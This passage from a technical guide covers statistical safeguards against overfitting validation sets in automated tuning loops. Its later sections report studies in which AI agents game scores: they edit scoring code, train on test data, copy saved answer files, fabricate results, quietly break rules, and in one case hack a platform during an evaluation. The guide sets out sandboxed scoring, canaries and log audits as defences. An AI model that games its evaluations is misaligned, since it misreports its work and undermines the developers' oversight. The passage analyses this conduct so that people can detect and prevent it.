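Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on pure noise, with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 attributes. The analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the ordinary held-out set, though its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout and a 4-point threshold, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, in which 20 attributes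 carried real information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

These settings were less strict than the proof requires. By the proof's formula, answering 100 questions to within 5 points would take about 5.5 million held-out examples, even with a budget of one. Thresholdout is therefore a sensible heuristic for a typical tuning loop, but it provides no usable guarantee there.

The basic form of Thresholdout also works poorly with flexible models. A fine-tuned spam filter may get 100% of its training messages right and 94% of new ones. That 6-point gap exceeds a 4-point threshold, so nearly every question would use up some of the budget. The theorem still holds if any other estimate replaces the training score. A developer could use a cross-validation score from the training data, or the score on a development portion that the agent may read but does not train on. Thresholdout would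 then use its budget mainly when the agent had overfitted to that score.

### One bit per model

Bertran, Roth and Wu reduced the Ladder's answer to a single bit. The scoring program keeps the best validation score secret and reports to the agent only whether each new model beat it. Before the run, the developer limits the number of queries and the number of improvements, and the run stops when it reaches either limit.

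Their experiments allowed 50 queries and 7 improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, since there is nothing to beat. By the time of the $j$-th improvement, the agent's only information from the validation set is which of the other 49 queries brought the remaining $j-1$ improvements. There are $\binom{49}{j-1}$ possibilities. Bertran, Roth and Wu divide the 5% failure probability equally among the seven improvements, so the half-width of the confidence interval is

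$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(2\binom{49}{j-1}\cdot 7/0.05\right)}{2n}}.$$

| Improvement | Possible histories | Half-width with 5,000 examples | Half-width with 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points | 9.7 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points | 12.6 points |
| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 points | 17.3 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points | 19.2 points |

With 5,000 examples, the intervals are narrow enough to show that a search made real progress, but they would rarely distinguish a good filter from a mediocre one if there were only 300.

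Accuracy near 100% varies less from sample to sample than accuracy near 50%, and a tighter version of the bound uses this. For an image classifier with about 94% accuracy on 5,000 images, it shrinks the last interval from 4.7 points on each side to 2.5 below and 2.0 above. But the interval is still wide when the validation set is small. A filter that scored 94% on 300 messages after seven improvements could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 81% to 99%.

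One-bit feedback did not measurably hurt the agents' results in the experiments described earlier. But it doesn't show the size of each gain, so the agent can't judge whether an improvement justifies a slower model.

All these guarantees assume that the validation examples come independently from the same source as future inputs, and that the agent learns about them only through the reported score. An agent that can open the validation file learns far more than one bit, however little the scoring program reports. An error message that quotes a validation example also leaks information. So does a base model that has memorized the set, which is why Bertran, Roth and Wu banned pretrained models on tasks such as ImageNet.

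The developer must also set the limits on queries and improvements before the run. Choosing them afterwards to make the interval look narrow invalidates the calculation.

### Requiring a gain larger than the noise

The Ladder reports a new score only when there is a clear gain. A loop can use the same idea and keep a change to the model only when the gain is unlikely to be luck.

*PACE* (2026) proposes a test of this kind for agents that rewrite their own instructions. The program starts with one unit of money and bets half of what it has on the new version at each item that exactly one of the two versions gets right. A win multiplies the total by 1.5, and a loss halves it. At a 5% error level, the program accepts the new version once it has 20 units, which takes eight wins in a row, or more wins if there are losses. The program can check the total after every item without invalidating the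 test. In an experiment with one real improvement available, this rule accepted it at every setting and accepted no false ones. When a loop instead accepted any higher score, 33% to 53% of the changes it accepted were false.

Fewer false acceptances do not necessarily lead to a better final model. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, compared several rules for accepting changes over whole runs, following a plan written beforehand. Small language models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank requests and solving math problems. When loops kept every rewrite that raised the validation score, their final validation score was 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on 600 unseen items with 16 validation items, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256.

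None of the stricter rules Hu and Tang tested reliably produced better models than keeping any candidate with a higher score. Requiring candidates to pass an ordinary significance test did much worse on question classification, scoring 7.4 points lower with one model and 12.3 lower with a larger one. Another rule, which chose the best candidate on half of the validation items and confirmed it on the other half, scored 1.6 points lower on average, a difference small enough to be chance.

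Their tentative explanation is that the best model so far usually has a lucky score. A new model has to beat that score, which is higher than the older model's real accuracy, so the simple rule is already stricter than it looks. Strict tests also need more than 16 items to detect a modest improvement.

The two studies are compatible because *PACE* counts bad decisions, while Hu and Tang measure the run's final result. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) controls false acceptances over all rounds together and reports higher final scores than *PACE*, so the design of the test also matters. A strict rule makes most sense when each change has its own drawback, such as more complicated code or a risk of breaking something. *SAGE* (2026) combines a significance test with a limit on how many items a change may break. For a search that only has to find a good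 model, a larger validation set is a safer choice than a stricter test.

### Budgets, rounding and repeated seeds

A query budget limits how many models the agent may score on the validation set. A program outside the agent should keep the count across all runs. Lowering the budget only slightly reduces how much the best score overstates accuracy through luck. For 80% accurate filters and 500 messages, halving the number of independent candidates from 100 to 50 reduces the expected overstatement from 4.5 to 4.0 percentage points. A budget helps more against an agent that combines information from many scores, as in the majority-vote attack.

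A budget also makes the agent test weak ideas elsewhere. It can use the development portion or cross-validation within the training data, then submit only promising models. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) uses the budget to calculate how large the validation set must be. The developer chooses the largest number of updates the loop may accept and the largest real loss any of them may cause, and a formula gives the required size.

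Rounding hides differences that are too small to mean anything, but it is weak protection by itself. Rounding a score on 500 messages to the nearest whole point reduces the information it can reveal from 9 bits to about 7. Kaggle rounded its public scores to five decimal places, which did not stop the majority-vote attack. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack works even when each reported score on $n$ labels is off by as much as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.6 points for 4,000 labels.

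A filter's score also varies slightly with the random seed used in training, so a change can appear to help because its run was lucky. If this variation has a standard deviation of 1 point, averaging four runs with different seeds reduces the uncertainty in one filter's score on 500 messages only from 2.0 to 1.9 points, because every run is scored on the same messages. Averaging helps more when comparing two filters whose scores have a correlation of 0.8. Most of the luck in the messages then cancels out, and averaging four runs of each filter reduces the uncertainty in the difference from 1.8 to 1.3 points. The loop should use the average across seeds, because picking the best seed would be another search.

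### Cross-validation, plain and nested

Cross-validation gives a steadier score than a single small validation set, but an agent that reuses that score for a hundred rounds of tuning can still overfit to it, as Dwork and colleagues note about their own experiment.

Nested cross-validation gives an honest estimate by repeating the whole search:

1. The developer divides the data into, say, five parts and sets one aside.
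2. The search runs on the other four parts, using cross-validation within them to choose a model.
3. The developer scores the chosen model once on the part set aside.
4. The developer repeats this for the other four parts and averages the five scores.

Afterwards, one more search on all the data produces the model to use. Each score belongs to a different model, so the average estimates how well the search procedure works. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends the method for datasets too small to spare a test set and cites a finding that the method's estimate is almost unbiased.

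Nested cross-validation takes many training runs. According to *RobustModelMaker* (2026), the number of models is the product of the outer parts, the inner parts and the configurations, so 50 configurations with five parts at each level take 1,250 runs. The estimate is valid only if every decision uses just the four outer parts that aren't held out. Fresh copies of an agent must therefore run five complete searches without seeing each other's notes, in addition to the final search. Agents are better suited to this method than people are, because a person can't forget the previous search.

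*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues that ordinary cross-validation is usually good enough for choosing a classifier, though it acknowledges that the winning score is too optimistic. The two positions are compatible if the developer uses ordinary cross-validation to choose the classifier and reports a score obtained another way. The case for ordinary cross-validation is weaker for an agent that can rewrite the training program than for a search over a few settings.

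*Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) describes a correction that takes less computation. It resamples saved predictions to estimate how much choosing the best configuration inflated that configuration's score. But it can't account for the choices an agent would have made after seeing different scores, so it is likely to correct too little in a tuning loop.

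### Choosing among the finalists

Toledo and colleagues found that their Kaggle agents often built a better solution than the one they submitted. *AIRA_2* (2026) addresses this by dividing the labeled data into separate sets for guiding the search, choosing the final solution and testing it. The agents see only scores from the search set. The selection set is not used until the search is over, so the agents can't overfit to it.

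This final choice also has selection bias, but much less. If five filters are each 94% accurate and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the best score on 500 fresh messages overstates that filter's accuracy by about half a point. The developer should report a score from another fresh set, or at least mention the bias.

All finalists need to be scored on the same examples. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that separate runs are hard to compare when each agent designs its own validation split, because their scores are not on a common scale. A hidden split solves this but leaves fewer labeled examples for training. Wang and colleagues instead rerun their two best candidates on the same validation tasks and keep the one with the higher average. This removes some of the luck in individual runs, but it still favors a candidate that happens to suit those particular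 tasks.

### The sealed test set

All the methods so far make the validation score less misleading. A sealed test set avoids the problem, because no choice in the loop depends on it. It needs a procedure that someone writes down before the first run:

1. A person or program outside the loop sets the examples aside, keeping related ones together, and checks their labels.
2. The same person records the metric, the passing score and what will count as the final model.
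3. When the search ends, the developer freezes the model together with its prompt and thresholds.
4. The holder scores it once and reports the result, whatever it is.

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, the experimenters wrote down their predictions and then scored each final solution themselves. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) fixed the test split before the agents began exploring. After the method was chosen, the researchers retrained it on all the other data where necessary and then ran the test. Retraining was legitimate because the test data had not influenced the choice of method or its training.

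Checking the validation set for errors before scoring any model keeps the corrections from favoring a particular model. Wang and colleagues sealed 110 programming tasks but excluded two because their official solutions failed the tasks' own tests.

If the final filter gets 470 of 500 sealed messages right, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 91.6% to 95.8%. The interval doesn't have to be adjusted for how many models the agent tried, because those messages were not used in choosing among them. If the filter had instead scored 94% on 500 validation messages after seven one-bit improvements, the sharper bound would give a much wider range, from about 84% to 99%.

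Sending the agent back to work after a bad result on the sealed set turns that set into a second validation set. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) explicitly requires a fresh held-out set for any model revised in response to held-out results.

Under the counting bound, a second reading does little harm if the agent learns only that the first filter failed. The agent has then received one bit, and the bound has to cover just two filters. A developer who plans for two readings can use a 97.5% interval for each, which widens the margin from about 2.1 to 2.4 points. The margin needed grows quickly if the agent sees the score, reads the mistakes or gets an unlimited number of attempts. A second attempt is therefore acceptable if the plan included it, the agent learns only "fail" and the report mentions both readings.

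### With only 500 labeled examples

A small project with 500 labeled messages may be reluctant to seal any of them, because sealed messages can't help train or choose the filter. The table compares a plan without a sealed set to one with 150 sealed messages. It assumes 50 candidate filters, each 80% accurate, with a correlation of 0.8 between their scores, and treats the cross-validation score as an average over independent messages.

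| | 400 for training, 100 for validation | 350 for training and five-fold cross-validation, 150 sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the scores guiding the search | 4.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Expected overstatement of the best score | 4.0 points | 2.2 points |
| Reported result | Winning validation score, with unknown bias | Sealed score, right on average, give or take 6.4 points |
| Training runs for 50 candidates | 50 | 250 |

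The plan with the sealed set gives better guidance during the search, because cross-validation uses each of the 350 messages for both training and scoring. It requires five times as much training, which is usually practical for a model small enough to need only 500 examples. The final filter also trains on 50 fewer messages. After reporting the sealed score, the developer can retrain the chosen filter on all 500 before deploying it, as long as nobody uses the sealed messages to make further choices.

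Hu and Tang's results support putting scarce data into the final measurement. They tested GEPA, a program that improves a model's instructions, with different numbers of validation items. With 16 items, its validation scores on question classification rose by 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. Larger validation sets made the reported gain more accurate but did not make the real gain detectably larger, partly because GEPA had time to try many more versions of the instructions when it scored each one on fewer items.

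They also found that even a small sealed set helps. In their loops with 16 items, scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused items reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. This took about a tenth as many evaluations as the search itself. The remaining error was still about as large as a typical gain, so 64 items are enough to detect a badly inflated score but not to confirm a small improvement.

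The same limit applies to the 150 sealed messages. A filter could make at most one mistake on them and still be shown, with 95% confidence, to have an error rate below 4%. A project that needs that assurance has to label more data, however it divides the first 500.

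## When the agent games the score

An agent can get around limits on feedback by finding the answers in a forgotten file, training on the benchmark, or changing the code that computes the score. Gaming the score, which researchers often call reward hacking, means raising it by exploiting how it is measured instead of improving the model at the task.

### Four causes of a misleading score

Suppose a spam filter's validation score climbs from 90% to 99% overnight, but its users notice no improvement. Any of these could have produced the same chart:

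- The agent followed every rule and kept the luckiest of many filters.
- Validation messages got into the training data by accident, for example when the agent merged two files.
- The metric has a flaw that the filter exploits. Perhaps the harness skips messages for which the filter gives no answer, and the filter has stopped answering the hard ones.
- The agent interfered with the evaluation itself, by editing the scoring code, inventing a result or looking up the answers during scoring.

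Three measurements on the saved filter help tell these apart. The developer first rescores it on the same validation messages, using a clean copy of the harness on a machine with none of the agent's other files. The developer then scores it on fresh messages with the same metric. Last, people check a sample of the fresh messages, including any for which the filter gave no answer.

| Cause | Same messages, clean harness | Fresh messages, same metric | People's check |
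|---|---|---|---|
| Honest selection | Still 99% | Lower, usually by a few points | Agrees with the fresh score |
| Accidental leakage | Still 99% | Lower, sometimes by much more | Agrees with the fresh score |
| Flawed metric | Still 99% | Still about 99% | Much worse than the score |
| Interference | Lower | Lower | Agrees with the fresh score |

Honest selection and leakage both make a filter score higher on the validation set than on fresh messages, so the developer also has to compare the training data with the validation set, remove any overlap and retrain. If the overlap caused the high score, the retrained filter will do about as well on the validation set as on fresh messages. The size of the gap is another clue. With 500 validation messages and 100 filters that are each 90% accurate, the best score overstates accuracy by at most about 3.4 points on average, so a gap of 9 points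 suggests something other than luck.

A flaw in the metric raises the score on a sealed test set too, so only a different kind of measurement can reveal it.

These checks show what happened to the score but not why. An agent that deliberately trained on the validation set produces the same numbers as one that merged the wrong files by mistake. Someone has to read the record of what the agent did to tell the two apart.

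### Choosing results by their test scores

A system can misuse a test set without breaking any rule it was given. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied two AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which run research projects and write papers about them. Each system produces several candidate experiments, then picks the most promising with an internal scoring step that has access to the test set results.

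To find out whether test results affected the systems' choices, Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 projects. The candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. The researchers then reversed the test scores and left everything else alone, so that the best candidate had the worst test score. A system that chose only by training and validation results would have made the same choices. The table shows how often each system chose the best and worst candidates, as ranked by training and validation results, in 200 trials per condition.

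| System | Best, original scores | Best, reversed test scores | Worst, original scores | Worst, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82.0% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems used the test set as a validation set, so their reported results have selection bias. In real projects, validation and test scores mostly agree, so the choice would rarely change this much. The developers can remove the bias by hiding the test results from the scoring step.

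### Training on the benchmark

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) observed agents training on test data, both accidentally and deliberately. They gave each agent a base language model, web access, one GPU and ten hours to raise the model's score on a named benchmark. The rules forbade training on the benchmark's test data, changing the evaluation code or using a different model. Another language model audited each run's code and data, and any run it flagged for cheating received the untrained model's score.

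When Rank and colleagues extended the study to more agents, the audit raised 23 contamination flags across five of them. Most often, an agent had downloaded the test questions and trained on them. One script repeated a set of 448 science questions ten times, with a comment giving overfitting as the purpose. Other agents copied test problems into files of supposedly synthetic examples, and one of them renamed the functions, which hid the copying. Claude Opus 4.6 also used a public dataset containing problems derived from the benchmark, a form of contamination that is harder to detect.

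Some agents studied the model's errors on particular test questions and wrote training examples to fix them. Pioneer Agent is designed to do the same with its validation errors. *PostTrainBench* counts using test questions this way as contamination because they also determine the final score. Using questions from a development portion would be ordinary tuning.

Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of the 23 flags, in 84 runs, and produced the best models on average. Rank and colleagues link rule-breaking to capability, because stronger agents are better at finding forbidden ways to raise their score. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-best average and no flags.

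In the clearest accidental case, GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on a function-calling benchmark's evaluation data without recognizing what it was, because the public copy stores that data under the name "train." Rank and colleagues class this as reward hacking, but it seems better described as accidental leakage, which inflates the score just as much.

### A judge that rewards the right words

One of the loops Wahi describes found a flaw in a metric without breaking any rules. The loop was improving the instructions for a contract-review agent, and a judge model compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, so the loop rewrote the instructions to make every explanation begin with a fixed passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects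 did not change.

The exact size of the rise is uncertain because the two rates come from different numbers of cases. The suites scored this way had at most 19 cases each, so 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, while 80.0% must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15.

The score would probably have risen similarly on unseen contracts if the same judge had graded them. The precision figure revealed the problem because it didn't depend on how the agent worded its explanations. A loop that uses a judge should therefore track at least one measure that the judge's preferences can't affect, and people should read some of the answers whenever that measure and the judge's score diverge.

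### Interfering with the evaluation

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) separated tampering with the evaluator from leakage of test data. Their agents worked on three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. In each run, the agent proposed edits to a fresh copy of the project, and a program applied them, trained the model and evaluated it.

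The program checked a hash of the evaluation code for changes, logged which files the training code read, and compared the reported score with one from an untouched copy of the code. It counted a changed evaluator as tampering and any reading of test data during training as leakage. If the two scores disagreed with no other evidence, it recorded the run as inconclusive. This was sensible because in control runs where the agent edited nothing, the scores still disagreed in 7 of 120 cases with one model and 4 of 120 with the other.

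Atinafu and Cohen compared four levels of access. They ran scripted attacks to find out how the score could be gamed. They also asked ordinary agents only to improve the metric, to see whether they would game it without being told to.

| Access | Scripted tampering | Scripted leakage | Ordinary runs compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | Always succeeded | Always succeeded | 50% |
| Score comes from untouched code | Blocked | Always succeeded | 0% |
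| Training code can't read test data | Always succeeded | Blocked | 50% |
| Both protections | Blocked | Blocked | 0% |

Locking the evaluator therefore did not stop agents from training on the test data, nor did closing off the test data stop them from tampering with the evaluator. The ordinary agents edited the evaluator in half of their runs but never read the test data during training, so with these agents, locking the evaluator alone would have seemed sufficient.

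The 50% figure is a poor guide to how current agents behave. Both underlying models were small and old, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Two agent designs each supplied half the runs, so the figure could mean that one design always edited the evaluator and the other never did. The zeros follow from the setup, because under the lock the reported score always comes from the untouched code. That is still a good reason to use the lock, because it works whatever the agent intends. The lock increased the median running time of ordinary runs by 25% to 31%.

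An agent can also inflate its score without editing anything. In some of Wahi's early runs, agents had access to folders where the software had saved earlier evaluation results, including the expected answers, and they opened the files and copied the answers. One agent wrote in its recorded reasoning that it would output the exact string it had found. These runs scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract-analysis cases. In a clean workspace without tools, the same agent instructions scored 32 out of 47 (68.1%). On six sets of cases, the runs with access to the answers all scored 100%, while the clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

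The clean runs took away the agents' tools along with the answers, which may explain some of the difference. Wahi had to add a strongly worded instruction to stop agents from repeatedly trying to call the missing tools. A fairer comparison would have kept the tools and removed only the saved results.

### The range of methods

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) sort the gaming they found in agents' research runs into eight kinds. The table gives an example of each and a check that would expose it.

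| Kind | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A results file with a perfect score that no model earned | Rescore the saved model |
| Grader hijack | Scoring code altered to keep the best run instead of the average | Rescore with a clean harness |
| Label leakage | Test data added to the training set | Score on fresh examples |
| Omission | The best checkpoint reported instead of the required final one | Repeat the required procedure |
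| Synthetic substitution | A smaller model swapped in for the required evaluation model | Rescore with a clean harness |
| Skipped work | Old predictions presented as a new method | Run the submitted method from scratch |
| Overfitting | Predictions forced to match the test set's known mix of labels | Score on examples with a different mix |
| Measurement exploit | Meaningless text returned during a speed test | Read the model's output |

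No single check covers the whole list. A clean harness would faithfully confirm the speed of a model that returned meaningless text.

### Are instructions enough?

The most direct test of instructions comes from Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*. They ran seven agents in a loop modeled on autoresearch, where a fixed, read-only program scored each solution on a public test set. The labels were in the workspace, but the instructions forbade using them except through the scoring program. Each task also contained a shortcut that raised the public score and failed on a hidden test set:

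- In one task, every record belonged to an entity, such as a user or device, with its own hidden offset. The public test set had the same entities as the training data, so an agent could look up an entity's past values, but the hidden set had new ones.
- In another, each public test record had near-copies in the training data with the same answer.
- In the last, the labels were coin flips, so no honest model could expect to be right more than half the time.

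Language-model judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with shared entities, 72.5% on the one with near-copies and 16.3% on the one with random labels. A read-only scoring program couldn't prevent this, because the shortcuts were in the data.

In half the runs, the instructions also warned against leakage, duplicates, overlapping entities and similar shortcuts. The warning lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3 points. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made almost no difference (56.3% with the request, 55.6% without).

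The 57.1% includes both deliberate cheating and ordinary optimization that ended up relying on a shortcut. Using a customer's past values is normal practice if the same customers will return. But the added warning removes most of that excuse, and more than half of the runs still used the shortcut.

The gap between public and hidden scores closely matched the judges' verdicts. On the task scored by accuracy, the median drop from public to hidden score was 25 points in runs the judges classified as reward hacking and half a point in the others. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this isn't independent confirmation. A small drop is not evidence of gaming, since 69% of the other runs also did at least slightly worse on the hidden set.

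Instructions worked better in other experiments. Li and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments, their agents rarely gamed the score when explicitly told not to. In a small pilot using the *PostTrainBench* setup, Prasad and colleagues found no cheating in four runs with the original rules, but cheating in four of five runs after they removed the rules against specific cheats. Agents may be better at obeying a ban on a particular action, such as training on test data, than at recognizing that a normal-looking modeling step is a shortcut.

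An agent can break even a clear rule during a long run. One agent in *PostTrainBench* noted after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models. After hours of failed training attempts, it generated the data at about the seven-hour mark without mentioning the rule. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context. Clear rules take very little effort to write and prevent some violations, but the validation score needs protection that doesn't depend on the agent remembering them.

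### Keeping the answers and the scoring code out of reach

The operating system can enforce a separation that the agent can't forget. For the spam filter, it would work like this:

1. The agent's workspace contains the training data and the development portion. It contains no validation messages, labels or saved results from earlier evaluations.
2. The agent submits a saved filter, including its threshold and any prompt.
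3. A process under another account runs the filter on the validation messages and saves its answers. This process has no network connection and no access to the labels.
4. A separate process compares the answers with the labels, using scoring code that the agent can't change, and returns only the permitted feedback.

Running the filter and checking its answers are separate steps because some model files can execute code when a program opens them. If one process did both, code written by the agent could run in the same process that holds the labels. The agent may need to read the scoring code to learn the required output format, so the developer can put a copy in its workspace, which the agent could edit without affecting the score.

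This setup prevents an agent from editing the official score or looking up the answers. Training data from the web can still contain validation examples, so the overlap checks described earlier remain necessary. The setup also can't fix a flawed metric or the parser and label faults that Wahi found.

Rescoring a saved model can confirm its score but doesn't show how the agent obtained the model. In *PostTrainBench*, an agent running on Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train the required base model, then submitted the publisher's finished version and acknowledged this in a comment in its script. Rerunning the training script from the base model would catch this even without the comment. If there are no fresh examples to test on, having a new agent rebuild the model from a short note can also expose training on the validation set.

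The agent may attack the barrier that keeps it away from the validation set. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Their main aim seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked rather than stealing answer keys, according to METR's outside inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

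### Cases that no honest model can pass

A faulty reference answer in one of the 47 contract cases accidentally exposed the copying in Wahi's runs. It required the agent to report a period in a standard opening passage as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract leads to that answer, but the agents with access to the saved results gave it. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose and calls them canaries. A perfect score triggers a search for leaks before anyone accepts the result.

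Canaries need more care when there are only two possible answers. Suppose the builder labels one plainly legitimate message as spam. A filter that misclassifies about 5% of messages will match this false label one time in twenty, so a search through a hundred filters would probably set off a false alarm. With ten false labels, a filter that hasn't learned them matches 0.5 on average. If its errors are independent, the chance that it matches five or more is about 0.006%, and the chance that at least one of a hundred such filters does is about 0.6%. A filter that had learned the labels would match nearly all ten.

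The harness should leave canaries out of the score that guides the search, because otherwise the loop would favor filters that match the canaries' false labels. Canaries can reveal that an agent looked up the answers or trained on them. They don't reveal a flawed metric, or a fabricated score of 97% reported without individual answers. Wahi acknowledges that an agent could also recognize a canary and deliberately fail it.

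Luo and colleagues applied a similar idea to whole datasets. They randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, so that no properly tested model could be expected to score above 80% or 70%. They found no sign that either AI scientist system had trained on the test data. But the flipped labels exposed another problem, because The AI Scientist v2 reported impossible scores of between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. The code and logs showed that in these runs it had used only part of the data provided or made up its own dataset, which its papers didn't always mention.

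### Reading the logs

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could find methodological faults in AI-generated research when half of the projects had one. The model was right 51% of the time when it was given only the final paper, which is about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time when it was also given the logs and code. Accuracy improved most for data leakage, rising from 45.5% to 80%. The researchers had inserted some of the faults themselves, and faults that arise naturally may be harder or easier to spot.

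With the logs, the auditor caught 78% of the faulty projects but still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one run in ten were faulty, fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. An audit this unreliable can help a person decide which runs to examine first, but it shouldn't reject runs by itself.

Finding exactly where an agent gamed the score is also difficult. Li and colleagues collected 169 transcripts of research runs that contained gaming, including 128 with commands that a language model had inserted. The median transcript had more than a million characters and 264 commands, one of which was part of the gaming. The researchers asked eight models to identify the offending commands. The best, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of them on average, and 70% of the commands it flagged were part of the gaming. Six of the eight models had F1 scores below 0.53. Every transcript contained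 gaming, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would report gaming in a transcript that had none.

Simple automatic records can help detect this. Atinafu and Cohen's program reports changes to the scoring code and attempts to open forbidden files, without interpreting what the agent was trying to do. It can miss files opened by other programs that the training code starts, so they suggest logging at the operating-system level. The agent must not be able to edit these logs.

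### Separate roles for proposing and accepting

An agent that proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep can let a bad one through. Wahi's system divides this work. One language model diagnoses failures on the training cases, a second drafts a change to the instructions, and a third reviews the draft. None of the three can open files, run tests or see the held-out cases. A coordinating agent runs the tests and applies the changes, but fixed rules limit which changes it may apply, even if the reviewer has approved them.

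The reviewer alone would have been a weak safeguard. Automatic checks stopped or reversed 13 changes, including six that the reviewer had approved and that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewer reads only the text of a change, which can't show how the system will behave afterwards.

The model that drafts changes gets up to three attempts and retains the reviewer's objections between them. A draft that passes on the third attempt may be an improvement, or it may only satisfy the reviewer. Wahi recognizes this as another form of the problem the system is meant to solve and limits the attempts partly for that reason.

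The coordinating agent is another weak point because it can read and write every file, including the held-out cases. In a tuning loop, it is safer for a fixed program or a person to control the held-out data, the scoring and the final decision, and for the agents to do everything else.
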